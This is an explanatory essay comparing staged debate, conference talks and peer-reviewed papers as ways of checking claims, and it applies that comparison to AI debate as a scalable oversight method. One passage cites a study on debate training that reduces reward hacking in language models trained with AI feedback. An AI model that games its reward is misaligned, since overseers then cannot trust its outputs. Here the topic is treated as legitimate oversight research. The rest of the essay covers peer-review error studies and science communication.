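# Debate as a way of establishing claims, in science and in the oversight of AI

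## Debates, conference talks and papers as forms of argument

In a formal debate, two sides defend opposing answers to a question under fixed rules, and a judge or an audience decides between them. Courts, parliaments and student societies all use versions of this format. Scientists also argue constantly, but they settle questions mainly through papers, which present a claim with its data, methods and references so that others can check it and reply. Conference talks play a supporting role, and many scientists distrust staged debates.

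In 2018, three researchers at the AI company OpenAI nevertheless proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems. Two systems would argue against each other before a human judge who may know far less than either of them, and the judge's verdict would help to train them. Other researchers have since developed the theory and tested the idea in experiments. Whether the scientists' objections also apply to AI debate depends on which features of human debate cause the problems and whether the AI version keeps them.

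### Formal debate

Student tournaments are a useful example because their rules are written down in detail. Under the World Universities Debating Championships' *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), a group of senior judges sets the question, called the motion. They announce it fifteen minutes before the start, along with a draw that gives each team its side regardless of what the speakers believe. During those fifteen minutes, the two members of a team may confer only with each other and may use no electronic device except a stopwatch or an offline dictionary. Eight speakers, four on each side, then get seven minutes each, so the whole debate takes about an hour. Speakers may not use props, including diagrams, so they have to describe any graph they want to discuss. At WSDC, the world championship for school teams, teams may take reference works into the preparation room for impromptu rounds,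 but only dictionaries and either a one-volume encyclopaedia or an almanac.

The judges try to think like an "ordinary intelligent voter", someone who reads newspapers closely but doesn't read technical journals. They set aside their own specialist knowledge and rely on what the speakers said, unless it is wildly implausible or contradicts common knowledge. Under the manual, style alone earns no credit and judges should see through fallacies, but they still rank the teams by how persuasive each one was. A win means that a team argued its side better in that debate, and with a different draw the same people would have argued the opposite side.

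Public debates between experts differ on this last point, since organisers invite people who already hold the views they defend. Brian Martin, who studies scientific controversies, analysed a climate change debate between the scientists James Hansen and Patrick Michaels. It included speeches, cross-examination, questions from the floor and closing remarks. The set question was whether scientific evidence proves that "we should limit greenhouse gas emissions because of climate change". Martin pointed out that this wording implies that evidence about the climate is enough to settle a policy question, and that both speakers accepted this. He also imagined someone who doubts that emissions will change the climate much but wants to cut them anyway. Such a person would probably never be invited, because the format has no side for them.

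### Ziman's contrast with science

In an article published in 2000, the physicist John Ziman compared debates with the way scientists disagree. The climate researcher Victor Venema quotes it at length in a blog post with the same title, *Are debatable scientific questions debatable?* (2014). Ziman describes a debate as a single public event, oral and adversarial, about a yes-or-no proposition. It nearly always ends in a decision, often by a vote of people who may know little about the subject. Scientific disputes differ in almost every respect. They consist mostly of written arguments and counter-arguments, published in journals over a long time for readers who already know the field. No one is formally appointed as proponent or opponent, attacks on a rival's motives are not allowed, and there is no final verdict.

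Ziman also thought that scientific disagreements seldom come down to one fixed proposition. When an observation contradicts a theory, the fault may lie in the theory, the instrument, or one of many untested background assumptions. Venema adds that most of the work is finding out which one failed. To debate a yes-or-no motion, the participants would have to assume that this work was already done.

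Venema goes further than Ziman and says that, in his experience, two-sided disputes are rare in science, because researchers can usually keep several possibilities open until the evidence comes in. He could think of only one from his own surroundings that had nothing to do with climate politics. It was about whether a particular fault in weather-station records, where the readings jump to a new level and soon jump back, happens more often than chance would produce. His group was building a test dataset to a deadline and lacked the staff to make one version with the fault and one without, so people had to take sides. The example suggests that a debate-like procedure is needed when people must decide by a certain date, which is nearly always the case in politics but often not in science.

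Conference talks are oral, like debates, but otherwise have little in common with them. The speaker chooses the topic, and nobody is assigned to argue the other side. According to Ziman, "a remarkably low level of verbal fluency is acceptable", and the chair customarily treats even an incomprehensible talk as worth serious attention. A physicist's essay, *Do scientists debate?*, describes the question time as usually quite short. If somebody raises an important point, the people concerned discuss it at length afterwards. The speaker may answer "I don't know", which in a debate would look like defeat. One reader of Venema's post objected that the real argument takes place aloud, around talks and in coffee rooms, and that papers only summarise it. Venema replied that people in those conversations care more about understanding than winning, and that an article normally holds more detail than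 any conversation.

A paper goes to a few referees (two to four, according to the physicist), who can ask for changes. The authors typically get about a month to make them. After publication, anyone who disagrees can send the journal a comment, the authors can publish a reply, and the journal can retract a paper that is badly flawed or fraudulent. Ziman noticed a further check in the survey of earlier work at the start of a paper. Authors know that a referee may belong to a rival camp and may reject a paper that treats that camp unfairly.

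| | Formal debate | Conference talk | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the question | Organisers | The speaker | The authors |
| Opposed sides | Yes, by draw or by invitation | No | No; critics come forward on their own |
| Medium | Speech | Speech, usually with slides | Text, with data, methods and references |
| Time | About an hour; at tournaments, 15 minutes to prepare | One short slot and a few questions | Weeks for each revision, and no limit on later replies |
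| Checking of sources | Hardly possible during the event | Possible afterwards | Possible, as far as the authors share their material |
| Who decides | Judges or a vote of the audience | Nobody | Editors and referees, on publication only |
| Verdict on the claim | Yes, or on who argued it better | No | No |

When a journal accepts a paper, it admits the paper's claim to the literature, where other researchers may build on it, attack it or ignore it. Outsiders often mistake this decision for a verdict that the claim is true.

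### "Debate" in the loose sense

People also use "debate" for any long disagreement among researchers. Scientific American's *That's Debatable* presents six "debates at the frontier of science", by which the magazine means open questions where the evidence allows more than one reading. These have no chair and no vote, and "controversy" is the better word for them. In *Epistemology, Controversies, and Pragmatics*, the philosopher Marcelo Dascal distinguishes controversies from what he calls discussions, which concern a mistake that can be corrected by an accepted procedure, such as a proof, a calculation or a repeated experiment. A controversy may begin with a specific problem, but it soon spreads to other problems and to methods, so the two sides no longer agree on what would settle it.

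Dascal's example is continental drift. Alfred Wegener proposed that today's continents had once been joined, partly to explain why similar forms of life occur on land masses now far apart. Opponents explained the similarity with land bridges that had since vanished, and questioned the identification of the fossils. The controversy lasted about sixty years and ended with nearly everyone accepting a much-modified drift theory because of evidence from another discipline, the study of magnetism in ancient rocks. According to Dascal, Wegener's original puzzle about living things was still unsolved. It is hard to see how a debate with a motion, a time limit and a vote could have accommodated this argument. Dascal thinks science needs controversies because serious criticism happens in them, a view compatible with Ziman's objections to staged debate.

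### AI debate and the terms it needs

The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. Developers shape a model's behaviour partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many questions, each answer receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward is easy to compute where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, but other answers need people to judge them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic method for using such judgements. Developers first train a model to follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences among answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they train the first model to give answers that the reward model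 scores highly.

Human oversight of AI only works if people can tell good answers from bad ones. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The work involves many small choices and some unstated requirements, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then writing up the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the finished product very hard to judge directly. Scalable oversight methods let people, or weaker models, supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. AI debate is one of these methods. In the original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems take turns making short statements and a judge picks the winner, which determines the training reward. OpenAI's announcement,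 also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. The judge may also be a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions in at most 150 words, while a smaller model judged.

Like a formal debate, AI debate has opposing sides and a verdict, but the exchange is normally in writing and leaves a full transcript. The purpose of the verdicts is to train the system that gives the answers, so, as Irving and colleagues point out, the system can answer without a debate once it is trained.

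### A worked example: the missing schools

Suppose a research team evaluates a school programme by comparing 500 pupils in it, 25 from each of 20 schools, with 500 pupils outside it. The team reports an average test score of 205 for the programme pupils and 200 for the others, and concludes that the programme raised scores by 5 points. But it left two of the programme schools out of its average, and the 50 pupils in those schools averaged 155. Including them lowers the programme average to (450 × 205 + 50 × 155) / 500 = 200, and the gain disappears.

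In Dascal's terms this looks like a discussion, since a recalculation should settle it. It could become harder to settle if the team defends leaving out the two schools, for example because they never properly ran the programme. Either way, somebody first has to notice that the schools are missing.

A referee has a few weeks to review the manuscript. If the paper gives both the number of pupils enrolled and the number included in the average, the referee can see that 500 has become 450 and ask why, and the authors then have time to redo the analysis. How often referees catch such discrepancies is an empirical question. If the authors describe a study of eighteen schools but don't share the data, the referee sees nothing wrong. Someone who obtains the full records years later can still publish a comment.

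The audience at a conference sees the average on a slide for perhaps a minute. A listener who happens to know the district may ask what happened to the other two schools. The speaker can promise to look into it and go over the records with the listener that evening, but does not have to, and most of the audience will leave remembering the 5-point gain.

A live opponent has the strongest motive to find the error. A prepared opponent could explain it in half a minute, using division that any audience can follow. Under tournament rules, though, the opponent would have had fifteen minutes to prepare and no access to the data. A judge who had read the study and privately spotted the gap would have to disregard it, because judges can't use specialist knowledge that no speaker has brought up. If the opponent did raise the gap, the speaker might answer that the two schools dropped out in the first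 week. That may be true, or the speaker may have made it up on the spot, just as the opponent could have made up the missing schools. The judge has to rule before anyone can check the data file.

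## How science checks claims through papers and talks

A referee could spot the missing schools only by comparing two numbers. A paper has room for both numbers, but a speaker with ten minutes would probably leave one out.

### What writing adds

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, collected the submitted manuscripts of 82 articles that *Nature* and its sister journals later published. The median manuscript had 8,500 words, which would take about an hour to read aloud. Of the manuscripts, 83% had supplementary material and 74% included computer code.

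Code is useful because a critic can run it. One of the 82 papers described a molecular simulation method that repeatedly solves the same kind of equation as new data come in. An AI reviewer in the study read the program and saw that it passed the data to a standard routine with no safeguard for two nearly identical pieces of data. The reviewer reported that the routine failed on such a case. A critic could not have discovered this failure from a slide. Shared data also help because anyone can recompute an average from them.

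A reader who doubts a paper's account of earlier work can look that work up, because the paper gives the reference. Venema, in *Are debatable scientific questions debatable?*, counts the slowness of written exchange as an advantage, since people can check details and rethink their position several times before they answer. He adds that he notices the gaps in his own understanding when he has to write something down. Writing also preserves the exact wording of a claim. A speaker can answer an objection by saying that the objector misheard, but anyone can quote a sentence from a paper, even twenty years later.

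### From disputation to the experimental report

European universities once taught and examined scholars largely through disputation, where one person defended a thesis aloud, others raised objections and a master presided. Physical science then sought the certainty of logic and geometry, where a valid proof compels everyone to agree. Around 1660 a group of English experimenters gave up this aim. They held that explanations in physics could only be probable, and that people could be sure only of "matters of fact", such as what had happened in a particular experiment. Shapin (1984), in *Pump and Circumstance*, follows this change through the writings of Robert Boyle, the group's most prominent member.

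Boyle got most of his facts from an air pump, which drew the air out of a large glass vessel so that he could watch what happened inside. The pump was very expensive and often leaked. Shapin could trace only six or seven pumps from the decade after the invention, and he was unsure about two of those, so hardly anyone could check Boyle's results directly.

Boyle wanted as many witnesses to his experiments as he could get. He compared this to a murder trial, where one witness is not enough to convict but two equally credible witnesses usually are. He and his colleagues showed experiments to the Royal Society, London's new scientific society, and he printed the names of professors who had watched. He also published instructions so that readers could repeat the work. According to Shapin, though, the most important method was a third one, writing reports so detailed that readers could picture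 the experiment and accept the result without having seen or repeated it. Shapin calls this "virtual witnessing" and the writing habits behind it Boyle's "literary technology".

Some of those habits look odd now. Boyle defended his very long sentences by saying that they kept all the circumstances of an event together, and he paid for engravings of his actual pump, shadows included, when a simple diagram would have been cheaper. Other habits are still familiar. He described failed experiments, partly to encourage beginners and partly to show that he wasn't hiding inconvenient results. He left a visible gap on the page between his observations and his interpretation of them. He wrote confidently about observations but used words like "perhaps" for their causes. He cited other authors as witnesses to facts, not as authorities who could settle a question.

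Actual replication mostly failed. Seven years after his first report, Boyle had heard of only one or two other working pumps and one or two new experiments by their owners, and by the mid-1670s little had changed. Readers therefore accepted most of his results on trust. The detail gave them good reasons to do so, since a long, consistent account that includes mishaps is hard to invent, but a careful liar could have managed it. Shapin points out that no report can list every circumstance that might affect an experiment, so even an honest author has to choose what to mention.

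### How many errors referees find

To measure how well referees check papers, several medical researchers have planted errors in manuscripts and counted how many came back in the reports.

In 1998, Godlee et al. took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses to it and sent it to 420 reviewers. They got 221 reports back. On average, a reviewer commented on two of the eight. They mainly tested whether hiding the authors' names from reviewers or making reviewers sign their reports would help, and neither changed the number of weaknesses found.

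*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Each reviewer received three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. Between papers, some reviewers attended a training course, some worked through a self-teaching package and the rest got no training. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The training had only a slight effect.

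A journal normally uses more than one referee, which helps. Finding 2.58 of nine errors is a rate of about 29%. If three referees worked independently and every error was equally easy to spot, the chance that at least one of them would report a given error would be 1 − 0.71³, or about 64%, and the editor would learn of five or six of the nine. The real number would be lower, because some errors are much easier to spot than others and referees tend to find the same ones.

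These counts may be unfair to the reviewers. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, described an experiment in which none of about 300 reviewers spotted more than five of eight planted errors. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, replied in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had been one of the 300. She had listed three fatal flaws, told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if they wanted, but they never asked her to. She thought other reviewers had probably done the same, so the number of errors they listed doesn't show how many they saw or whether they judged the paper correctly.

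Her point explains why reviewers who rejected a paper listed few errors. It works less well for the others, because someone content to see the paper published had no reason to stop at three flaws. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who did not recommend rejection listed fewer errors than those who did. The error reviewers caught most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, one of the most serious errors a clinical trial can have. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, but fewer than 40% of the rest did.

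Reviewers also have little time. According to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis of trials that tried to improve reviewing, reviewers in one trial spent a little under two hours on each manuscript, with or without training. That is enough time to follow an argument and notice a problem, but not to rerun an analysis and look up forty references.

Referees also often disagree about whether a paper is good enough. NeurIPS, a large AI conference that reviews full papers as a journal does, had two separate committees judge about a tenth of its submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. Kim and colleagues report that each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Since the conference rejects most submissions, the committees still agreed on which papers to accept more often than if they had picked papers at random, but acceptance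 is weak evidence about any single paper. Smith (2006) wrote in *Peer review* that the system's defects are easier to identify than its attributes, and that it shows no sign of going away.

### What AI reviewers find and miss

AI systems now review large numbers of papers. AAAI, another large AI research conference, used one to review all 22,977 submissions to the main part of its 2026 programme. Researchers have also begun to test such systems by planting errors in papers.

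Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was far too easy for the models, so he made it harder, mostly by deleting things. In one paper, he removed the sentence explaining how the main measure was calculated. Out of eleven systems, the best found 71 errors and the worst 30. Together they found 93, because different systems often caught different errors. The seven they all missed were omissions. For one of them, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported every measure and every exclusion, and no system mentioned it.

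Leaving out two schools without saying so would be an error of this kind. A reader can check a wrong number against the rest of the paper, but to notice an omission they have to know what should be there. This is hard for a person or a model that has only the manuscript.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, so nobody knows how many of the top system's 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, were right. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 preprints (papers posted online before journal review), half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. They also gave each system clean copies of the papers to measure false alarms. The best system found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, and most systems had false-alarm rates below 10%. The choice of model made a large difference. With the same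 one-sentence instruction, one leading model found 60% of the astrophysics errors and another found 12%.

Misrepresented sources were the hardest errors to catch. The experimenters had, for example, altered a value quoted from another paper or reversed that paper's conclusion. In astrophysics, eleven of the twelve systems found at most 27% of these errors. The twelfth, which the experimenters had built themselves, has to download and read the cited papers, and it found 47%. In machine learning, the best general-purpose models did at least as well without reading the cited papers, apparently because they had learned the literature in training. So references make a claim easier to check only for a reader who opens them or remembers what they contain.

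Planted errors may not resemble the ones that authors make. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) describes a test on 29 real errors in equations or proofs. They came from 26 mathematics and computer science papers that their authors later had to correct or retract. An ordinary model given a single request caught more than half of the errors, and Google's more elaborate tool caught nearly all of them. However, people had already found all of these errors, so they may be easier to catch than errors that nobody has noticed.

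Kim and colleagues compared AI and human reviewers on the same 82 manuscripts. They asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms from the reviews, and counted a criticism as good if it was correct, significant and well supported. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, met that standard with 60% of its criticisms, compared with 48% for the best-rated human referee on each paper. The comparison slightly favours the models, because they were instructed to make at most five points per paper, while human referees made about nine on average and may have included more minor ones. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human did, often because they lacked knowledge of the conventions of a small field or lost track of material spread over several files.

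In the same study, about a quarter of the AI reviewers' points matched nothing that a human had raised. On the study's measure of overlap, two AI reviewers had 21% of their points in common, while two human referees had only 3%. A second AI reviewer therefore adds fewer new criticisms than a second human referee.

### Conference talks and question time

A conference talk usually comes before the paper, and often the paper never follows. *Full publication of results initially presented in abstracts* (Scherer, Meerpohl and colleagues, 2018), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 425 reports that had tracked 307,028 conference abstracts, the short summaries that speakers submit. It found that 37.3% of the abstracts led to a full publication. Because some reports had followed their abstracts for only a few years, the reviewers also estimated the share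 published after ten years, which was 46.4% for all abstracts and 68.7% for those on randomised and other controlled trials.

Conference abstracts with a statistically significant result were 31% more likely than others to be published as full papers, so someone who reads only journals will see too many successes. Talks that never became papers were not necessarily wrong. *How should systematic reviewers handle conference abstracts?* (Scherer and Saldanha, 2019) reports that the reason researchers most often give for not publishing is lack of time.

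Abstracts are still a poor basis for a conclusion. As Scherer and Saldanha explain, most are not peer reviewed, and researchers often rush a limited analysis to meet the deadline. When a paper follows, it usually differs from the abstract only in small ways, most often in the list of authors, the number of participants or the size of the effect. In the schools example, we would expect the number of participants to change if the team had given its talk before the last two schools sent in their scores.

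Conference audiences get very little time to question a speaker's claims. In *Towards women-inclusive ecology*, a study of an international conference, 47 of 218 talks received no questions, and the others received one or two on average. *Gender-based disparities and biases in science* reports 257 questions for 66 talks at an online bioinformatics meeting, or about four each. University seminars leave more time for questions. La Fonte's *Seminar dynamics, perceptions and gender at the EUI Economics Department* reports about nineteen audience questions per seminar.

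Most research on question time is about who speaks. In *Men ask more questions than women at a scientific conference*, Hinsley, Sutherland and Johnston (2017) found that men asked 1.8 questions for every question from a woman, after allowing for the make-up of the audience. The ratio was the same among younger researchers. At the bioinformatics meeting, women made up half of those attending and asked 30% of the questions. Session hosts don't always seem to be the cause. At the congress studied in *How Can We Make Scientific Events More Inclusive?*, they did not appear to pick women less often. In a survey reported by Inside Higher Ed, women said they had kept quiet because they didn't feel clever enough or couldn't work up the nerve.

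A listener may notice a fault in a talk and never mention it. No one knows how often this happens. To find out, someone would have to plant errors in talks, as Schroter and colleagues did in manuscripts, and compare the errors listeners noticed with the ones they mentioned.

### The adversarial parts of ordinary science

Scientists criticize each other's work, sometimes fiercely. The climate scientist Kate Marvel refuses to debate basic science in public, but in Scientific American's *Why I Won't Debate Science* she admits she was drawn into a long and bitter argument about how fast soil dries in the sun. She has also seen passionate fights over satellite viewing angles. She thinks these arguments would make dull television but move the science forward.

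Journals publish such arguments as comments and replies, which according to *Do scientists debate?* can get quite heated. The practice is as old as the experimental report. Three critics published responses to Boyle's first book on the air pump, and he answered each one. He had already drawn up rules that critics should attack findings, not people, and that anyone who turns out to be wrong should say so publicly. He wanted to win opponents over and thought insults would only make enemies of them.

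Boyle's exchange with the Jesuit Franciscus Linus shows how narrow a scientific dispute can be. Linus accepted Boyle's observations but rejected his explanation that air is springy. Boyle praised Linus for doing his own experiments and took his acceptance of the observations as support for them. When the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens reported a result that seemed to conflict with Boyle's explanation, Boyle suggested that Huygens's pump leaked, which could be tested.

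Referee reports are adversarial in a weaker sense. A referee looks for faults and can hold up publication, but many of the comments are closer to advice. One human referee of the molecule-simulation paper suggested a comparison with a more established method and asked whether the new one would also work with a more accurate type of calculation. Accepting such suggestions can improve the paper, whereas accepting an opponent's point in a debate usually only helps the other side.

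Seminars have a rougher reputation, and a hostile question in front of colleagues can be hard to answer on the spot. Hostile questions may be less common than people think, though. In the economics department with nineteen questions per seminar, observers classed only 2.4% of the questions as negative in tone. A polite question can also be devastating, but the speaker can still check and answer next week.

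Critics in science also choose their own targets. They can object to a single step without defending the opposite conclusion, as Linus did, and they lose only the argument if they change their minds halfway through. A debater has to defend an assigned or declared side to the end. But after the referees finish, nobody in science has the job of looking for faults. Rival groups will probably scrutinize the claims that matter to them eventually, but claims that matter to nobody in particular may never get close scrutiny. Correction can be slow even when many people care. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper linking a vaccine to autism, and it did not retract the paper until 2010.

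## Arguments against settling scientific questions by live debate

The argument about vaccines and autism continued after the retraction. In 2016 Andrew Wakefield, the doctor who had claimed the link, released a documentary that presented him as the victim of a conspiracy, and an Irish radio station asked the scientist David Robert Grimes to debate him. Grimes urged the producer to reconsider. The producer said a rival station was offering to interview Wakefield unopposed, so Grimes agreed. In Scientific American's *Debating Antivaccine Cranks Debases Science and Harms the Public*, he recalls that Wakefield called him an agent of a drug-industry conspiracy and that the exchange then grew angrier. The station broadcast a shortened version that left out all of Grimes's criticisms. Grimes now thinks taking part was a mistake.

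Scientists who turn down invitations to live debates tend to give the same few reasons. They say that good speakers win even when the evidence is against them, that false claims are quicker to make than to refute, and that nobody can check a source on stage. They also say that giving each side a place on stage makes a lopsided question look evenly balanced, and that arguing for a side biases the person arguing. Each of these reasons rests on premises that might be wrong, and researchers have tested some of those premises.

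### Speaking skill

If the members of an audience can't judge the evidence for themselves, they will go by which speaker sounds more convincing. Sounding convincing depends on talent and practice, which people can have whether or not they are right. If all this is true, the result of a debate before such an audience is poor evidence about the claim.

Kate Marvel writes in Scientific American that her first reason for refusing to debate climate science is that she would almost certainly lose. She says the skills of a good scientist, such as coding, aren't necessarily the ones that win over an audience.

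*Why I Keep Hosting Debates* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2022) argues that formal debates limit the effect of charisma and let ideas compete on fairly equal terms, because the rules treat both speakers alike. Such rules stop a fluent speaker from talking for longer or interrupting, but they can't make the other speaker fluent, and that difference may still be enough to decide a vote.

Holding several debates with different speakers would roughly cancel out differences in skill if those differences arose by chance, but skill may tend to favour the side with less scientific support. More debates would then repeat the bias. Martin (2000) gave dozens of anti-nuclear talks in Australia and advised one of the movement's leading debaters. In *Behind the scenes of scientific debating*, he reports that, in his experience, a side with little money and little support among scientists may rely heavily on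 one talented speaker who has studied the issue for years. Establishment scientists have less reason to master the subject or practise debating.

Much of this skill is preparation that the audience never sees. According to Martin, debaters try out their arguments on friends, keep the ones that work in public and hide the weak points of their case. They have already heard nearly every question the audience asks, and they get the last word. Martin wrote down these expectations before he read the transcript of the climate debate between Hansen and Michaels, and the transcript largely fitted them. Neither speaker made any real concession, and no questioner came close to exposing either of them. Hansen warned the audience that Michaels had honed statements that sounded good but would not pass scientific review. Listeners who didn't know the research could not tell whether this warning was fair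 or was itself a debating move.

Martin expects speakers to be more rigorous in front of an audience that knows the subject. Such an audience can also rely more on the evidence and less on the delivery. The objection is therefore strongest when laypeople decide the result, and they most need to be told who is right.

### The Gish gallop

A "Gish gallop", named after the American creationist Duane Gish, is a rapid series of false or misleading claims, too many for an opponent to answer. If each side has seven minutes and one speaker spends 20 seconds on each claim, that speaker can make 21 claims. If each claim takes two minutes to refute, the opponent can deal with only three, leaving 18 unanswered. The claims can contradict one another, and each still needs its own answer. Marvel complains of opponents who believe at once that the Earth is cooling, that it is warming naturally, and that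 humans are warming it but the warming is good.

The gallop works, though, only if the audience also gives the speaker credit for every unanswered claim. The audience might instead stop believing the speaker after seeing a few claims refuted, and an opponent can encourage this by explaining the tactic.

Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch tested replies of this kind in a 2019 study, which the surgeon David Gorski examines in Science-Based Medicine (2026). They ran six online experiments with 1,773 participants, who read or listened to a speaker arguing against vaccination or, in one experiment, against action on climate change. Some participants got no reply to the speaker, while others got one from an advocate for the science, who gave the facts, exposed the misleading technique, or did both. For example, when the speaker demanded that a vaccine be 100% safe, the advocate could describe how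 laboratories monitor every batch or point out that no medical product, not even aspirin, is 100% safe.

The two kinds of reply each reduced the damage to people's intention to get vaccinated or to act on climate change by about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. Using both was not clearly better than using one. Schmid and Betsch concluded that an advocate can prepare for most arguments against vaccination with only five key messages, because the same few topics and techniques recur.

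Gorski doubts that exposing the technique would be enough against a real gallop. He thinks the advocate also has to point out one or two glaring errors, since otherwise the audience has no reason to believe the accusation. In the example that Schmid and Betsch print, the sceptic makes a single argument in about 110 words and the advocate answers in about 160. A gallop works because it leaves the opponent too little time to refute it, but here the advocate had more time than the sceptic, so the example can't show whether Gorski is right.

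### Checking sources on stage

Listeners who hear two speakers contradict each other, as in the example of the missing schools, have hardly any time to look up the facts, so they have to choose which speaker to trust. Martin thinks only someone who already knows the evidence can reliably tell when a speaker is evading or lying, because few people can detect lies just by watching someone.

Gorski describes an online debate from December 2025 between Mikhail Varshavski, a doctor with a popular YouTube channel, and a group of supporters of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary. Varshavski told one of them that Kennedy had claimed one in three children has diabetes, when the real figure is one in 300. She changed the subject to false statements made during the pandemic, without disputing the number or defending Kennedy. Viewers at home could have paused the video and looked up the figure.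 Recording a debate therefore removes part of the problem, as long as viewers don't have to vote immediately afterwards. Martin adds that speakers are much more careful about what they say when they know someone is recording them.

Some sources are much harder to check than a diabetes figure. In the early debates about nuclear power, supporters could cite the Rasmussen Reactor Safety Study, which had calculated a minuscule risk of a major accident. A critic who looked up the study could confirm that it gave this result, but would have needed expertise and a lot of time to judge whether the calculation was sound. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl later changed how people saw the risk. Debates with long written submissions and paid judges allow more time for this kind of checking, so the objection applies mainly to debates held in one evening.

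### Two chairs and the appearance of an even split

A debate gives each side the same number of speakers and the same amount of time, so viewers may conclude that experts are evenly divided. If experts aren't, the debate has misinformed those viewers, even if every statement in it was true. Morin's *To debate or not debate?* cites surveys in which 98% of scientists accept that humans evolved and 88% think genetically modified food is safe to eat, but only 62% of Americans accept evolution, and 39% think genetically modified food is worse for their health.

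Grimes thinks some people seek debates for this effect. Tobacco companies promoted fringe researchers to make the harm from smoking look uncertain, and a 1969 industry memo stated that "doubt is our product". He thinks antivaccine activists don't care whether they lose a debate, because it gives them an audience and makes their position look respectable.

Morin's experiment comes close to testing whether debates mislead people about expert opinion. Students at a university in the western United States rated a series of statements on a seven-point scale, read an extract from a real debate about climate change, evolution or genetically modified food, and rated the statements again. Morin also varied the sceptic's title, attributing the same words to a politician, a religious figure, a scientist or the president of an organisation. Of the 305 students who finished, he analysed the 208 who could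 correctly name the topic and the sceptic's title.

On two of the topics, the students became more certain that scientists agree, whereas they should have become less certain if presenting two sides in a debate makes experts look divided. Their average certainty rose from 4.45 to 5.03 for the safety of genetically modified food and from 4.13 to 4.64 for evolution, but did not change significantly for climate change. Their own belief that genetically modified food is safe also rose a little, from 4.10 to 4.48, but their belief in evolution did not change significantly. The sceptic's title made no detectable difference, although some of the groups were too small to show one, and only seven students read the evolution extract with a scientist as the sceptic.

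However, Morin had added a sentence to every extract saying that scientists generally agree on the issue. No group read that sentence without a debate, so the experiment can't show whether the debate itself had any effect. The evolution result is also fairly weak. Morin compared ratings before and after reading on five measures for each of three topics, and roughly one of fifteen such comparisons is likely to look significant by chance. His students also read a short extract rather than watching a live debate. The experiment does suggest that a debate need not make experts look divided if someone clearly states how many experts are on each side. It is unknown whether this would be enough for a television audience.

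### How arguing for a side affects the debaters

Scientists are supposed to change their minds when the evidence changes. If defending a position makes people believe it more strongly, whatever the evidence, a scientist who debates in public may judge the evidence less well afterwards.

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, tested whether this happens at four international debating tournaments with 473 debaters and 19 motions. Tournaments suit the question because they assign sides at random. At the start, before anyone knew the motions, future proposers and opponents held the same beliefs on average. After learning their sides and preparing their speeches, debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true, and accurate answers improved their chance of winning money. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the EU, one statement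 was that more than 35% of UK respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without border checks.

By then, debaters had come to rate statements that helped their own side as about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. After an hour of hearing both sides, the gap was still about 5 points, and the small drop may have been due to chance. Debaters were also more confident than their opponents that teams arguing their own side in other rooms would win, by about 6 points before the debate and 8 after. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. Experienced debaters showed about half the bias in their factual beliefs, but they were just as overconfident in their side as other debaters.

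These effects are modest, about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies. Debaters could list more of their opponents' arguments afterwards than before, so the effects did not come from ignoring the other side. The gap in factual beliefs between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters also shrank during the debates. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that this happened because many debaters were arguing against their own politics. Arguing for an assigned side may therefore strengthen people's belief in that side and weaken the views they already held.

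Experts in public debates aren't randomly assigned their sides, so the experiment can't measure how much debating strengthens the views they already hold. Martin thinks it does strengthen them, because debaters lose ground whenever they concede a point. The tournaments also gave debaters a reason to be biased, since those who happened to believe in their assigned side got higher scores.

Whether this bias spoils the verdict depends on who decides. The tournament judges, who had no side to defend, answered the same factual questions slightly more accurately than the debaters did. Some bias in the debaters can therefore be acceptable when a separate judge decides. Scientific controversies have no such judge, and the researchers who argue must also eventually decide whether to accept the claim, so their bias does more harm than that of tournament debaters.

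### What happens when scientists refuse

The entrepreneur Steve Kirsch offered the vaccine researcher Paul Offit $1 million to debate vaccine safety, and Offit declined. Offit said that only the strength and reproducibility of the evidence mattered, not what either of them said on stage. Kirsch replied that refusing was unscientific and cited Schmid and Betsch in support.

Schmid and Betsch did find a risk in refusing to debate, since the sceptic did the most damage when nobody replied. Replies did not backfire, even among American conservatives and people with little confidence in vaccines. If anything, these groups benefited most, although Schmid and Betsch treat the subgroup results as only suggestive. But in five of the six experiments, the audience usually ended up less favourable to the science than it had been at the start, even when an advocate took part. They therefore make an exception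 when refusing would lead the organisers to cancel the event.

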